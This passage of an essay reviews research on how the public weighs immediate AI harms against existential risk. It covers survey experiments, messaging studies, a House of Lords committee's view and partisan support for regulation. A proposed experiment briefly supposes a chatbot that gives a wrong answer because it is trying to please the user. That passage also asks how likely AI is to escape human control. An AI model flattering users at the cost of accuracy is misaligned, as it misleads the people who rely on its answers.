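In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. A statistical analysis of which ratings rose and fell together also put the two kinds of risk in separate clusters. People therefore seem to judge these risks separately rather than have one general fear of AI that any bad news increases equally. But the immediate risks Hoes and Gilardi studied were mainly social harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They did not test whether people distinguish a chatbot's factual errors from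 misaligned goals.

A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, draws a larger conclusion from the result, citing it as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is more careful. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual people, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The difference matters because a parliamentary committee has limited time, and a morning it spends on extinction is one it cannot spend on bias. Participants in an experiment face no such limit and can rate every risk nine out of ten.

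Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI. If campaigners who fear extinction focus on these more familiar harms, they may win support for regulation from people who have never considered extinction. That could blur the difference between the two kinds of concern in public debate, although the study did not test whether it does.

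### The experiment still needed

Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor those on how people judge AI's abilities tested whether seeing a chatbot's factual errors changes people's concern about catastrophe. Any claim that a screenshot of an AI recommending glue on pizza makes people more or less afraid of AI is still a guess.

Researchers could test this by showing one group a chatbot's false answers and another group correct answers to the same questions, then asking both how likely AI is to escape human control. The average rating might be misleading, however, because the two popular arguments from mistakes lead to opposite conclusions about the risk. If 30 in every 100 people decided that alignment is failing and raised their rating by two points, while another 30 decided that AI is too weak to be dangerous and lowered theirs by two, the average would stay the same even though most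 of the group had changed their minds. Researchers would therefore also have to ask people what they thought the errors showed.

Researchers could also tell one group that a chatbot gave a wrong answer because it had never seen the right one, and another group that it had the right answer but was trying to please the user. If both groups became equally worried about losing control of AI, that would be direct evidence that people treat mistakes and wrong aims alike.

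### What governments have done with the arguments

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee considered catastrophic risks less likely but did not rule them out, and it noted that nobody has reliable early signs of dangerous abilities spreading out of control.

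According to this account, the committee ranked the dangers by how soon they would arrive and how likely they were. The ranking is open to dispute, but the committee did not base it on chatbots' mistakes or confuse those mistakes with a lack of capability. Several of the near-term dangers on its list would get worse as AI became more capable.

*WHO and artificial intelligence* quotes research that found a "remarkable ambivalence" in AI policy documents between strong narratives, which describe AI as humanlike, transformative or even superintelligent, and weak ones, which describe particular applications. A government can reasonably use both, for instance by setting accuracy standards for hospital software in one chapter and discussing superintelligence in the next. But it would be wrong to treat the software's errors as proof that discussing superintelligence is either unnecessary or urgent.

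Loyalty to a camp may influence such judgements more than anything people infer from chatbot errors. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics replied that the letter paid too much attention to speculative risks and too little to existing harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* describes the stereotypes that grew around this dispute, in which people who care about discrimination dismiss recent progress in AI as hype and people who fear extinction believe the progress is real.

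The paper calls this picture a caricature, but a caricature can still affect what people say. Someone who joins one side may adopt its view of AI's abilities along with its priorities, and only afterwards collect chatbot mistakes to support that view. If so, correcting the argument's logic would change few minds, because the mistakes were not the reason for the belief. The paper also notes that the two groups support many of the same policies, including stronger regulation and assessments of AI's impact, so a confused debate need not produce bad laws.

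In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation of AI. Legislators can see from this that regulation has support, but not whether voters want chatbots to give fewer wrong answers, companies to keep powerful agents under control, or both.
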